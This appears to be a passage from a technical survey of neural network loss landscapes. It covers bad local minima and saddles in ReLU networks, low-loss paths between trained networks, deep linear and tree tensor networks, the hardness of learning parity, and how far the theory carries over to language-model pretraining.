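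Units with negative head weights cannot correct these errors, because they would have to lower the output in the middle by more than they lower it at the two ends on average. A ReLU unit's output is convex in the input, so its value in the middle is never above the average of its values at the ends. A unit with a positive head weight that is on at only one end would help, but no active unit points that way any more.

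The starting weights must be smaller than a threshold divided by √m, where the threshold depends on the data but not on the width. The failure therefore persists as the number of units goes to infinity. Known convergence theorems for infinitely wide networks do not rule it out, because they assume differentiable activations or infinitely many data points.

The proof also assumes that each head weight starts at least as large as the length of its unit's hidden weights, so the head weights cannot change sign. When the hidden weights start larger, some head weights change sign and the network fits these three examples. But on a more complicated dataset, a network that started this way still got stuck at the equivalent of five units, although an exact fit needed eight.

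### Weight decay after early alignment

In Theorem 2 of Boursier and colleagues, the network fits the data almost exactly but does not reach the solution with the smallest penalty. The number of examples equals the input dimension, which is at least three. The inputs have length 1 and lie close to specified directions. The targets are positive and equal v*·x for a fixed vector v*, so a single unit can fit them all.

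Fitting the examples with two units gives a smaller weight penalty than fitting them with one. A second unit that is active on only one example can supply part of the output there, so the first unit's weights can shrink. This reduces the penalty by more than the second unit adds. A global minimum of the penalized loss therefore has units with at least two different directions.

Each unit's hidden weights start with length α in a random direction, and its head weight is α or −α. If α is small enough and λ is small compared with a power of α, gradient flow goes through three phases with a probability of at least 1 − (3/4)ᵐ:

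1. While the weights are still tiny, the units with positive head weights that are on for at least one example turn towards a common direction. All other units switch off for every example, and from then on weight decay only shrinks them.
2. The aligned units grow and turn together until the sum of their product vectors is close to v*. This happens too quickly for weight decay to have much effect.
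3. Weight decay slightly reduces the norm in exchange for a small error. The active units become perfectly aligned, and the inactive ones shrink to zero.

The final network computes max(0, u·x) for a single vector u close to v*. Its mean squared error is at most λ²/μ, where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' second-moment matrix. This network is not a global minimum when the width is two or more.

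The limit is usually a saddle point, because an inactive unit that has shrunk to zero could grow in a direction that lowers the norm without changing the fit. Gradient flow never moves in that direction, since the unit gets no gradient from the data. The limit is a local minimum only if no unit is zero, which becomes exponentially less likely as width increases.

Boursier and colleagues tested these predictions with five input dimensions, 100 hidden units, λ = 10⁻⁵ and a step size of 0.01. They tracked the effective rank of the hidden weights, a continuous measure of how many independent directions the weights span. With large initial weights, the effective rank stayed near 5 while the network fitted the data, which took about 1,000 passes, and fell only after about ten million passes. This delay is plausible because weight decay alone shrinks a weight by only 2 parts in 10 million per step.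 With small initial weights, the effective rank fell within the first 1,000 passes.

The mean squared error ended near 10⁻⁸ at all starting sizes, but the number of directions differed. Large starts ended with three directions, as in the global minimum, and small starts ended with one. Five runs at each of three intermediate sizes show the transition:

| Standard deviation of starting hidden weights | One direction | Two directions | Three directions |
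|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/32 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1/64 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Large starting weights helped training find the global minimum here, but the orthogonal case shows that they are not always enough. The one-direction solution may still be useful because it is the simpler network. Boursier and colleagues see this sparsity as a possible benefit of small starting weights.

### A convex version of the training problem

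The convexity inside each region extends to the whole problem if every possible type of unit has its own product vector and each vector stays in the cone of weights that produce its on/off pattern. This is because the outputs are then linear in these vectors and the penalty is a sum of their lengths. Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024) use this reformulation to study the original network in *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality*. The original network has the same lowest loss as the convex problem once its width reaches a threshold of at most n.

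When the width is at least n + 1, a path leads from any weights to any global minimum without the penalized loss ever rising. The landscape therefore has no bad valleys, even though n + 1 is far below the width in the region count.

Kim and colleagues also cite a 2017 result for the claim that all local minima are global at this width. The aligned network in Theorem 2 is a counterexample if none of its units is zero. Small changes to its weights leave every unit on for every example, so the network stays linear on the training data, and it has the lowest penalized loss of any such linear function. It is therefore a local minimum but not a global one, at any width of two or more. A path out of it first moves all the weight into one unit at constant loss, then uses a freed unit to lower the penalty.

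An unpenalized skip connection can remove bad points without extra width when the input is a single number. Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, look for the smallest weights that classify every example with a margin of at least 1. For inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 with alternating labels, a four-unit network without a skip connection has points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a minimum at objective values of 7 and 11, although the lowest value is 6.

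With the skip, every point that satisfies these conditions is a global minimum, provided the labels switch at least three times along the line and the positions of the data points meet a mild condition. The skip again absorbs the effect of reversing a unit, here without increasing the objective. For the logistic loss with a weak penalty, Drabik and colleagues prove the same for every stationary point that classifies all the training examples correctly.

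### Why the convex version does not extend to ordinary deep networks

The weight decay penalty on a unit is proportional to its output only because the weights of two layers are multiplied to produce that output. If the weights of L layers are multiplied, the smallest penalty for an output of size p is proportional to p^(2/L). For three layers this is p^(2/3), which is not convex and has infinite slope at zero.

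Kamber and Parhi study the simplest case, in which three trained numbers multiply to match a target t:

(t − xyz)² + (λ/3)(x² + y² + z²).

Near zero, the penalty grows with the square of the weights but the improvement in fit grows only with their cube, so zero is a strict local minimum for every positive λ, however large t is. With λ = 4, zero is the global minimum only when t is below about 2.48. As t rises past that value, the product of the weights at the global minimum jumps from 0 to about 1.24.

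The same comparison of powers applies to any ReLU network with at least three trained weight layers, no biases and squared loss. If λ is small enough that fitting the data lowers the total loss, including the penalty, then setting all the weights to zero gives a strict bad local minimum, and so a bad valley, at any width. The guarantee for two layers therefore cannot extend to these networks. The valley can be very small, however. In the example with t = 1, it extends only to about λ/3 along the line x = y = z.

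*Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap* (Wang, Ergen and Pilanci, 2021) obtains an exact convex version at any depth by changing both the network and the penalty. The network sums the outputs of many separate deep branches, and the penalty raises the size of each layer's weights to the power L, the number of layers, instead of 2. This makes the penalty on a branch proportional to its output again. The paper also shows that for ordinary linear networks with three or more layers and several outputs, the convex dual problem generally gives only a lower bound on the best loss.

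### How closely practice resembles small starting weights

Networks trained in practice often learn features, as networks with small initial weights do, but their initial weights are usually too large for these theorems to apply. In the network with five inputs and 100 hidden units, standard Kaiming initialization would give the hidden weights a standard deviation of about 0.63, ten times the largest value in the table. The head weights would be about the same size as in the table. Kaiming initialization also lets head weights change sign, which both theorems rule out.

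Boursier and Flammarion cite experiments in which early alignment occurred in larger architectures trained on real data. They suggest that initial weights of intermediate size may best combine a good fit with useful features, but there is little theory for this range. Early alignment in a deep network does not prove that its training stops at a bad point, because the proofs of failure cover only two-layer networks on particular datasets.

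Whether training reaches the global minimum also depends on the optimizer. Eshima and Yamada divide a two-layer network's output by a factor s that grows with width. If the penalty coefficient shrinks more slowly than 1/s, setting all the weights to zero becomes the only global minimum in wide enough networks. In their experiments with large penalties, SGD shrank the weights to zero as predicted, but AdamW did not. Adam also avoided the collapse when the penalty was part of the loss, even though zero was then the global minimum. The way AdamW applies weight decay therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and Eshima and Yamada do not explain why the optimizers differ.

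## Low-loss paths between trained networks

Bad local minima are hard to search for in a large network, but researchers can train the same network twice and look for a path between the two results along which the loss stays low. They have found such paths in deep image classifiers. Several theorems also predict these paths, but for much wider networks, so the width conditions do not explain the experiments. The proofs mainly work by moving hidden units that the network can do without, and this may still explain the paths found in practice.

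### Sublevel sets

A sublevel set consists of all weights whose loss is at most some value c. It is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a path inside it. If a global minimum exists and every sublevel set is connected, there are no bad valleys. The converse fails because a sublevel set can have several pieces that each contain a global minimum.

The two-unit network from the first section shows this. With both head weights fixed at 1, inputs 1 and −1, and targets 1 and 2, the global minima are (1, −2) and (−2, 1). On the straight line between them, the loss rises to 1. A better path lowers w₁ to 0, follows the line w₁ + w₂ = −2 to (−2, 0), and then raises w₂ to 1. The loss on this path never exceeds ½. No path has a lower maximum loss, because at some point one of the outputs must be zero. The sublevel sets therefore have two pieces when c is below ½ and are connected when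 c is ½ or more.

Connected sublevel sets do not rule out flat bad minima such as the one at (0.6, 0.4), and neither does the absence of bad valleys. *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* (Freeman and Bruna, 2016) points out that connectedness guarantees only that an arbitrarily small move from somewhere on such a plateau reaches lower loss.

### Freeing hidden units

Venturi and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with a trained head has no bad valleys if it has at least n hidden units for n examples. The result holds for any convex loss and any continuous activation. Each unit's outputs on the n examples form a vector with n entries, and the proof uses these vectors to build a path:

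1. If one unit's vector is a combination of the others, shift its head weight onto those units. The network's outputs stay the same, and the unit ends with a head weight of zero.
2. This unit no longer affects the output, so change its hidden weights at no cost until its vector adds a new direction. Repeat until no new direction is available.
3. Keep the hidden layer fixed and move the head in a straight line to its best values. The loss is convex in the head weights, so it never rises on the way.

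Steps 1 and 3 change the head, so the proof fails if the head is frozen. Rescaling a unit's hidden weights instead would not fix the proof, because it cannot change the sign of the unit's head weight.

The argument hardly uses the data or the architecture. Venturi and colleagues warn that it does not address the geometry that matters for the population loss. They prove that for every width of a two-layer ReLU network with at least two input dimensions, there are data distributions for which the population loss has bad valleys with arbitrarily high barriers.

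Random starting weights largely avoid these valleys. For squared loss and hidden weights drawn uniformly from a sphere, a network with width of order (1/λ) log(1/(λδ)) has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a path from its starting weights along which the loss never rises and gets within λ of its lowest possible value. The path changes only the output layer. Venturi and colleagues expect training that layer alone to work worse in practice than training both layers.

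### How barriers shrink with width

With unlimited data, a network usually has no exactly redundant units, so freeing a unit raises the loss. Freeman and Bruna limit this rise by merging units whose weight vectors point in similar directions. They then give the freed units the weights of a good smaller network and shift the output layer's weights to those units. When there are more units in the same space, their weight vectors are closer together, so merging them raises the loss less.

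For two-layer ReLU networks with squared loss, bounded hidden weights and a penalty on the output weights, any two networks can provably be joined by a path along which the loss rises by at most order m^(−1/d), where m is the width and d the input dimension. This bound is very weak for images. With MNIST's 784 inputs, halving the bound takes 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many hidden units, a factor of about 10²³⁶.

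*From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (Baturin, 2026) proves related rates for losses whose slope with respect to the output is bounded, such as cross-entropy. The results assume that the hidden weight vectors have length at most 1 and that the objective penalizes the absolute values of the head weights. For two or more inputs, the barrier above a fixed level is at most of order m^(−1/(d−1)), provided the level is higher than the lowest value that networks of any width can approach. Between near-optimal networks, the bound is of order m^(−1/(d+1)). With a single input, there is no barrier once the network has four units.

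Baturin tested the model on 384 data points with one, two or four inputs, using widths from 8 to 128 and the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. For all 720 pairs of trained networks with at least 16 units, the better of two path-finding methods found a path on which the loss stayed within 0.000017 of the chosen level. Along straight lines between networks, the median rise in loss was 0.048.

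The results with cross-entropy were less clear. The rise reached 5 percent of the level when the level was the same for all widths, and 80 percent when it varied with width. These figures are upper limits, since a better search might find a lower path. The experiment also doesn't confirm the predicted rates, because every trained network with 32 or more units had at least four inactive ones, so the search had spare units without merging any.

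### Deep networks with very wide layers

Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, extends the argument to fully connected networks of any depth, with every layer trained and any convex loss. Leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope when off, need fewer wide layers than ordinary ReLUs:

| Activation | Layers that must be wide | Width | Guarantee | Width for CIFAR-10 |
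|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | One hidden layer | n | No bad valleys | 50,000 |
| Leaky ReLU | First hidden layer | 2n | All sublevel sets connected | 100,000 |
| ReLU | Every hidden layer | n | No bad valleys | 50,000 |
| ReLU | Every hidden layer | 2n | All sublevel sets connected | 100,000 |

For leaky ReLUs, the layers after the wide one must also become steadily narrower.

The factor of two gives the first layer room for units from both networks at once. The path from network A to network B starts by changing A's weights until its output depends on only n of its first-layer units. The other n units can then become copies of n independent units from B. Next, the second layer's weights shift onto these copies, and A's original units can then become copies of the rest of B's first layer.

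Both networks now have the same first layer, and its outputs on the n examples are linearly independent. Because a leaky ReLU is invertible, one can work backwards from any choice of network outputs to second-layer weights that produce them. Each network's outputs then move in a straight line towards the same low-loss target. The loss is convex in the outputs, so it never rises above its starting value. An ordinary ReLU turns every negative input into zero, so it is not invertible, and for ReLU networks the theorem instead requires every layer to be wide.

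With two or more hidden layers, this argument also holds for a frozen head of full rank, because the second layer's weights serve the same purpose as the head in a two-layer network.

The theorem does not guarantee that training succeeds. Nguyen gives an example of a function with connected sublevel sets on which gradient descent from a bad starting point descends forever without approaching the minimum.

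### Paths between trained image classifiers

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with ten copies of each from different random starts. They used plain convolutional networks, ResNets with 20 to 56 layers, and DenseNets with 40 and 100 layers. To connect two copies, they placed a chain of intermediate networks on the straight line between them. They then used gradient descent to move each intermediate network sideways to lower loss, and added more networks wherever the loss between neighbours was still high.

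The training loss along the final paths was essentially the same as at their endpoints. The test loss also stayed nearly constant, although the share of misclassified test images rose slightly. Finding a path took about as much computation as training the network once.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found that a low-loss path between two trained networks can consist of two straight segments joined at a single bend. They trained only the bend, repeatedly picking a random point on the path and adjusting the bend to lower the loss there. For VGG-16 and deep ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the training loss and test error stayed nearly constant along the path. On the straight line between two CIFAR-10 networks, the test error reached 90 percent for VGG-16 (no better than guessing),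 80 percent for a 158-layer ResNet and 66 percent for the Wide ResNet.

Huang and Deng attribute connected valleys to two symmetries, rescaling units and reordering them. These symmetries cannot be the whole explanation, because neither changes the function a network computes, and that function does change along low-loss paths. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of the network at one end of a path with those of the network 40 percent of the way along it. This lowered the test error as much as averaging the predictions of the two separately trained networks at the ends.

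The experiments provide little evidence about bad minima elsewhere, because both ends of every path come from successful training runs. The network that Goldblum and colleagues started at a linear solution got stuck, so it would never be used as an endpoint.

More recent work finds curved paths in other kinds of network. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) connects networks trained on addition modulo 97, using a method that earlier researchers developed for transformers. Along the path, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85 percent, with little variation over ten repetitions.

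### Straight paths after reordering

In the two-unit network, swapping the units of (−2, 1) gives (1, −2), so the barrier between the two solutions disappears. The barrier between larger networks may also come mainly from the order of their units. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains that straight low-loss paths typically require either that the two networks share the early part of their training or that the units of one are reordered to match those of the other.

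Baturin cites a proof by Ferbach and colleagues that reordering units is enough to give a low-loss path between sufficiently wide networks trained by SGD. As the width grows, the units of two such networks behave like two large samples from the same distribution, so most units in one network have a close counterpart in the other.

Transformers have more symmetries to match. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) reorders the units of each feed-forward layer to make the two networks' weights as similar as possible. It also pairs up their attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Many different sets of weight matrices give the same attention head, so the method compares heads using products of these matrices that are the same for every such set. Finding the best order is computationally intractable in general, so the method improves the order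 one layer at a time.

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that a clear loss barrier remains after this alignment. Its experiments use GPT-2-style models with about 30 and 50 million weights, trained on 983 million tokens. The paper also constructs an example in which different optimizers provably reach different parts of the zero-loss set, separated by a barrier. Whether two trained networks are connected can therefore depend on how each was trained.

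### Whether spare units explain the paths

The networks in the experiments are far too narrow to meet any of the width conditions. For CIFAR-10, Nguyen's condition would require a first hidden layer with about 307 million weights, while the smaller DenseNet that Draxler and colleagues used has about one million in total. Nguyen calls the theorems a stepping stone and says they do not directly apply to these classifiers. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that there is still no general theorem for arbitrary deep networks.

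The proofs require this much width because they cover every possible pair of weight settings, including those in which every unit is essential. Trained networks may have some units that are not essential. Baturin describes an explanation by Kuditipudi and colleagues based on dropout stability, meaning that the loss stays low when many units are removed.

A low-loss path joins two trained two-layer networks, A and B, if each still works with half its hidden units after its output weights are adjusted. First, A's output weights move to their adjusted values, which leaves half of A's units unused. These units can change without affecting the loss, so they become copies of the half that B needs. The output weights then shift to these copies, and the remaining units copy the rest of B. Finally, the output weights move to B's original values. The output weights always move in a straight line while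 the hidden layer is fixed, so if the loss function is convex, the loss along the path never exceeds the highest loss among the two original and two reduced networks. This holds for any number of training examples.

Dropout stability fits the experiments better than a width of n or 2n, because it concerns trained networks and can hold at ordinary widths. Draxler and colleagues interpret their paths similarly, suggesting that a network can keep making good predictions while a large part of it is restructured. They also cite earlier work on networks with one hidden layer, which found high barriers between minima with three hidden units but found that these barriers disappeared when more units were added.

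Dropout stability does not explain why training produces networks with spare units. Baturin writes that Shevchenko and Mondelli partly explain this by showing that SGD solutions become more dropout-stable as networks get wider, so the barriers between them vanish. This argument applies only to weights that training reaches. Nguyen leaves open whether greater depth could remove bad valleys from the whole landscape when every layer is much narrower than n.

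## A deep model with no bad valleys that is still hard to train

Some deep models have no bad valleys even when their layers are narrow. The simplest are deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. Tree tensor networks, which extend deep linear networks to nonlinear functions, also have no bad valleys. However, they can represent functions that gradient descent cannot learn in a reasonable time.

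### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one trained matrix after another, F(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x. The output is always a linear function of x, but the loss is not convex in the weights.

In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) proved that every local minimum of a linear network with squared loss and one narrow hidden layer is a global minimum. They conjectured the same for deeper linear networks. In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi (2016) proved it for any depth and any layer widths, under mild conditions on the data. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result to every differentiable convex loss if the hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input layer, or all at least as wide as the output layer.

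When the product of the later matrices has full row rank, changing W₁ alone can produce any small change in the overall matrix. A local minimum in the weights is then also a local minimum of linear regression, which is convex. The rank-deficient cases are harder and take up most of the proofs.

Baldi warned early on that the large number of saddle points might cause problems for gradient descent. Kawaguchi showed that every saddle has a direction of downward curvature if there is one hidden layer, but that some saddles have none if there are two or more. The origin of (xyz − 1)² is an example of a saddle with no such direction.

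Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that when each layer is a single number, the number of training steps can grow exponentially with depth. The gradient for each weight contains the product of all the others. Normally distributed starting weights have an average size below 0.8, so the product of 50 of them has an average size below 0.000015. Experiments with 25 × 25 matrices suggest that wider networks can have the same problem. Shamir notes that noise, adaptive step sizes or other starting weights might avoid it.

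Deep linear networks still can't be used to test whether a good landscape makes hard functions learnable, because they represent only linear functions, and linear regression would find the same solution directly. Kawaguchi also derived a version for ReLU networks, but it assumes that each path through the network is on or off at random, independently of the inputs and weights. Averaging over this randomness makes the network linear again.

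### A tree that computes a Boolean formula

Furman and colleagues therefore study tree tensor networks. Each node uses a trained array of numbers to combine the vectors arriving from below into one vector, which it passes up. The result is linear in each incoming vector separately but not in all of them together, just as xy is linear in x and in y but not in the pair. If every node has only one incoming vector, the tree is a chain of matrices, which is a deep linear network. The length of the vector on an edge, called the bond dimension, corresponds to layer width.

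To compute with such a tree, write the bit 0 as the vector (1, 0) and the bit 1 as (0, 1). Nodes with incoming vectors (a₀, a₁) and (b₀, b₁) can then compute AND and OR:

AND(a, b) = (a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀, a₁b₁)

OR(a, b) = (a₀b₀, a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + a₁b₁)

A tree with bond dimension 2 can represent any Boolean formula that uses each variable at most once. The formula (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄), for example, needs three nodes with eight weights each. For the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, the two AND nodes output (0, 1), which stands for 1, and (1, 0), which stands for 0. The OR node combines them into (0, 1). Training starts with other values for the 24 weights and has to find values that give the same outputs.

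### Two theorems and a way down

Furman and colleagues assume that the tree can represent the target exactly, and they study the squared error averaged over all possible inputs. They prove two theorems, both checked in Lean:

- Every local minimum with minimum norm is global and has zero loss. Minimum norm means that no other weights with the same outputs have a smaller sum of squares.
- Every critical point with nonzero loss is rank-deficient. At some edge, the weights of an adjoining node use fewer independent directions than the bond dimension allows.

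The bond dimensions only have to be large enough to represent the target, whereas the theorems for deep ReLU networks require a layer with about as many units as training examples.

A small example shows why the first theorem requires minimum norm. Three outer nodes feed a central node, and the target is a 3 × 3 × 3 table with three ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The network has learned two of the ones. Its central node also contains six weights that have no effect because the outer weights that would connect them to the output are zero.

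The network can learn the missing entry only if those outer weights grow. If they grow by a small amount δ, the idle weights create errors of order δ in other entries, which raise the loss by order δ². The missing entry grows by order δ³ at most, so the loss rises overall and the point is a bad local minimum.

Setting the six idle weights to zero leaves the outputs unchanged and reduces the sum of squares from 14 to 8. Raising one weight in each of the four nodes from 0 to t can then lower the loss, because it adds t⁴ to the missing entry and changes nothing else.

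The same two moves give a path to lower loss from any point with nonzero loss, whether or not its weights have minimum norm. The path first leads to minimum-norm weights at constant loss, and the loss then decreases. The Lean check does not cover this corollary. Minimum-norm weights stay bounded as long as the outputs do, so a valley's lowest point cannot lie at infinity, and the landscape has no bad valleys. Bad local minima can still exist because the constant-loss part of the path may be long.

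Furman and colleagues list what can go wrong when a condition of the first theorem fails:

| Condition | Without it |
|---|---|
| Minimum norm | Idle weights can create a bad local minimum, as in the example |
| The tree can represent the target | Bad local minima can exist, for example with bond dimension 1 and three or more inputs |
| Squared loss | Even a linear network with a narrow hidden layer can have bad critical points |
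| No loops in the network | Rings can have bad local minima even with much larger bond dimensions than the target needs |

The average over all possible inputs matters too, since the theorems don't cover the loss on a finite sample.

Gradient flow keeps the weights at minimum norm if they start there, but ordinary random weights usually do not meet this condition exactly. Weight decay pushes the weights towards it at an exponential rate, but it adds a penalty to the loss, and the theorem concerns the loss without one. With three or more nodes, the penalized loss has a local minimum where all the weights are zero, for the same reason as in deep ReLU networks.

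### Why gradients reveal little about parity

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. A set of n bits has 2ⁿ subsets, each with its own parity function, and a tree with bond dimension 2 can compute any of these functions. Two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated.

This makes the gradient almost useless for finding the right set. Let h be the target parity, written as 1 or −1, and p the network's output. For the loss ½(p − h)², the derivative with respect to a weight w is the average of (p − h)·∂p/∂w over all inputs. Only the h·∂p/∂w part depends on the target. Because the 2ⁿ parities are uncorrelated, the squared averages of h·∂p/∂w for all the parities sum to at most the average of (∂p/∂w)². For a random parity, the expected square is therefore at most that average divided by 2ⁿ.

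Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, prove this bound for any differentiable network. The informative part of the gradient is typically at most about 1/1,000 of the size of the output's derivatives with 20 bits, and about 1/33,000 with 30 bits. In their experiment, a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 10n units did no better than guessing once there were around 30 bits.

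Michael Kearns had already proved, more generally, that no statistical-query algorithm can learn every parity in polynomial time. Such an algorithm can query the data only for averages, and each answer has a small error. Gradient descent is such an algorithm because a gradient is an average. For parities of k out of n bits, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) gives the requirement that T/τ² be at least of order nᵏ, where T is the number of queries and τ is the permitted error. The data contain enough information, since solving a system of linear equations modulo 2 recovers the k bits from a number of examples proportional to n.

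In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out two gaps in the theorem. It allows the errors in the answers to be adversarial, and it shows only that each algorithm fails on some parity, not why a particular one, such as the parity of all n bits, should be hard. They prove that a fixed parity can be hard to learn for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, normally distributed starting weights and a linear loss, trained by gradient descent with random noise. The number of steps needed grows exponentially with the number of bits in the parity.

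*Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the parity of all n bits in polynomial time if its hidden weights start at 1 or −1 at random, but not if they start normally distributed. In principle, SGD can escape the statistical-query limit. According to *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021), SGD on specially designed networks can simulate any algorithm that learns from examples if the gradients are precise enough for the batch size.

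A wide network could still fit a finite sample of parity labels exactly, just as image classifiers fit random labels. The hardness concerns the loss over all inputs.

### A saddle that flattens as inputs are added

Bad valleys cannot explain why tree tensor networks are hard to train, so Furman and colleagues propose very flat saddle points as the explanation. They examine a tree for the parity of all n bits, with n/2 bottom nodes that each receive two bits. If every weight is ½, the network gives both possible answers the value ½ for every input. At this point, the gradient is zero and the loss is 1/8.

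To improve on this, all the bottom nodes and the root have to change together. If any one of them stays the same, its output carries no information about parity, and changing the others does not help. Within a small distance r, the loss can therefore drop by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1), so this is a saddle of order at least n/2. Furman and colleagues conjecture that the order is n − 2, and they checked this numerically for 4 and 8 inputs.

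They state the result for powers of two, but the argument also works for 20 inputs and ten bottom nodes. The power of r is then at least 11. One route from the saddle to a perfect solution is a straight line on which every node turns gradually into an XOR gate. After a fraction t of the way, the loss is (1 − tⁿ⁻¹)²/8:

| Fraction of the way | Loss removed, 4 inputs | Loss removed, 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|
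| 0.1 | 0.2% | Less than 10⁻¹⁶% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 0.0004% |
| 0.8 | 76% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

With 20 inputs, the loss has fallen by less than four parts in a million when the network is halfway to the solution. Other routes may lower the loss faster, but near the saddle the drop is at most proportional to the eleventh power of the distance from it.

Such flatness can greatly slow gradient flow. At a saddle with downward curvature, starting ten times closer only adds a constant to the escape time. If the loss instead falls as the eleventh power of the distance from the saddle, the speed is proportional to the tenth power, and starting ten times closer multiplies the escape time by about a billion.

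However, nobody has proved that training from a random start comes near this saddle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attribute the failure on parity to uninformative gradients and say it does not seem to come from saddles or bad local minima. Their bound applies throughout weight space, so gradient descent could fail without approaching a critical point. The statistical-query theorem guarantees only that some parity is hard for these trees, and that parity may not be the one over all n bits.

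### What an explanation of fast training would need

Suppose someone proved that a realistic class of deep networks has no bad local minima for any target. The theorem would hold for parity, which standard networks can represent but gradient descent usually fails to learn, so it could not by itself explain why training on images or text is fast. Furman and colleagues argue that an explanation has to use some property that practical targets have and worst-case targets lack.

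A good landscape may still help in practice. Furman and colleagues describe SGD on fresh examples as gradient descent on the population loss with added noise. If a barrier of height Δ surrounds a bad minimum, the escape time grows roughly as e^(Δ/ε), where ε is the noise level. A saddle has no such barrier, so noise may move SGD away from it, and they acknowledge that flatness alone may not be enough to slow training. Their calculation assumes equally strong noise in all directions and at all weights, which they call unrealistic.

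The model also lacks two basic features of deep ReLU networks. First, its nodes cannot become inactive, so it has no counterpart to the bad minima in which ReLU units are inactive on every example. Second, it cannot reuse values. Each input enters the tree once and each node passes its result to a single parent, while a hidden unit in an ordinary network feeds many units in the next layer. Furman and colleagues suggest adding an operation that copies vectors. Tree tensor networks with copying are equivalent to neural networks whose activation multiplies two linear functions of the input, but the landscape theorems do not yet cover networks with copying.

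## Pretraining a language model

Language-model pretraining misses the size condition that the region counts require by a factor of several hundred. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes its models in enough detail to check one against each assumption. The model in the table has 170 million weights and follows the design of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. In one run it processed about 160 billion tokens from a sample of roughly 100 billion, so it went through the text about 1.6 times.

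| | Region counts | Model with 170 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | No more than the trained weights | About 590 distinct tokens per weight |
| Widest hidden layer | About n/d units for two layers, more than n for deep networks | 3,072 units |
| Depth | Fully connected layers | 8 transformer layers |
| Activation | ReLU | SwiGLU, which is smooth |
| Output head | Frozen | Trained |
| Loss | Squared | Cross-entropy |
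| Regularization | None | Weight decay of 0.1 |

SwiGLU has no sharp on/off threshold, so this model has no activation regions to count. The full-rank lemma holds at any single setting of the weights, so it could still apply, but only if the Jacobian can have full rank.

### More tokens than weights

Each position in the training text is one example. The model reads the preceding tokens, called the context, gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

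Larger models have a similar ratio of tokens to weights. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) study OLMo-2 7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*. Its pretraining used 4 trillion tokens, or about 570 per weight, and a later stage called mid-training used another 50 billion.

Even with only one output per position, the Jacobian would have 4 trillion rows and a rank of at most 7 billion, the number of weights. A zero gradient then gives 7 billion equations for 4 trillion errors, which leaves at least 99.8 percent of the dimensions of the error vector unconstrained. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the model has about 29 million outputs to fit for every weight. Some contexts repeat, especially the short ones at the start of a training sequence, but even if only one context in a hundred were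 distinct, there would still be 40 billion distinct contexts, more than the number of weights. The argument that a zero gradient implies zero error therefore does not apply, though this does not show that bad minima exist.

The theorems for very wide layers do not apply either, for the same reason. A layer with 4 trillion units needs at least 4 trillion weights, far more than OLMo-2 7B has. Lavie and colleagues define the overparameterized regime as having far more parameters than training samples, and call it the only feasible choice for costly models such as language models. If each token counts as a sample, OLMo-2 7B is far outside that regime.

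When every batch contains new text, training follows the population loss rather than the loss on a fixed dataset. Training for many passes over a small text would be closer to the setting of the finite-data theorems. For the 170-million-weight model to have at least one weight per token, the text could contain at most 170 million tokens, and processing 160 billion tokens would then take about 940 passes.

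### The full-rank argument with cross-entropy

For a single training example, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a token's score is that token's predicted probability minus its target. The target is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for all others.

Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. If the derivatives of all these differences, on all examples, are linearly independent, the gradient can be zero only where every probability equals its target of 0 or 1. Finite scores never give those probabilities, so a region where this condition holds contains no critical points, including bad minima and saddles. The cross-entropy loss can only keep falling as the weights approach the region's boundary or grow without limit. Under squared loss, the same condition allows critical points, but they must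 all be perfect fits.

This conclusion also follows from a weaker condition, that the gradient vectors of the individual examples are linearly independent, because such vectors cannot sum to zero. Each example contributes one vector, so the condition requires only as many weights as examples, regardless of vocabulary size. OLMo-2 7B has fewer weights than examples, so it fails even this condition.

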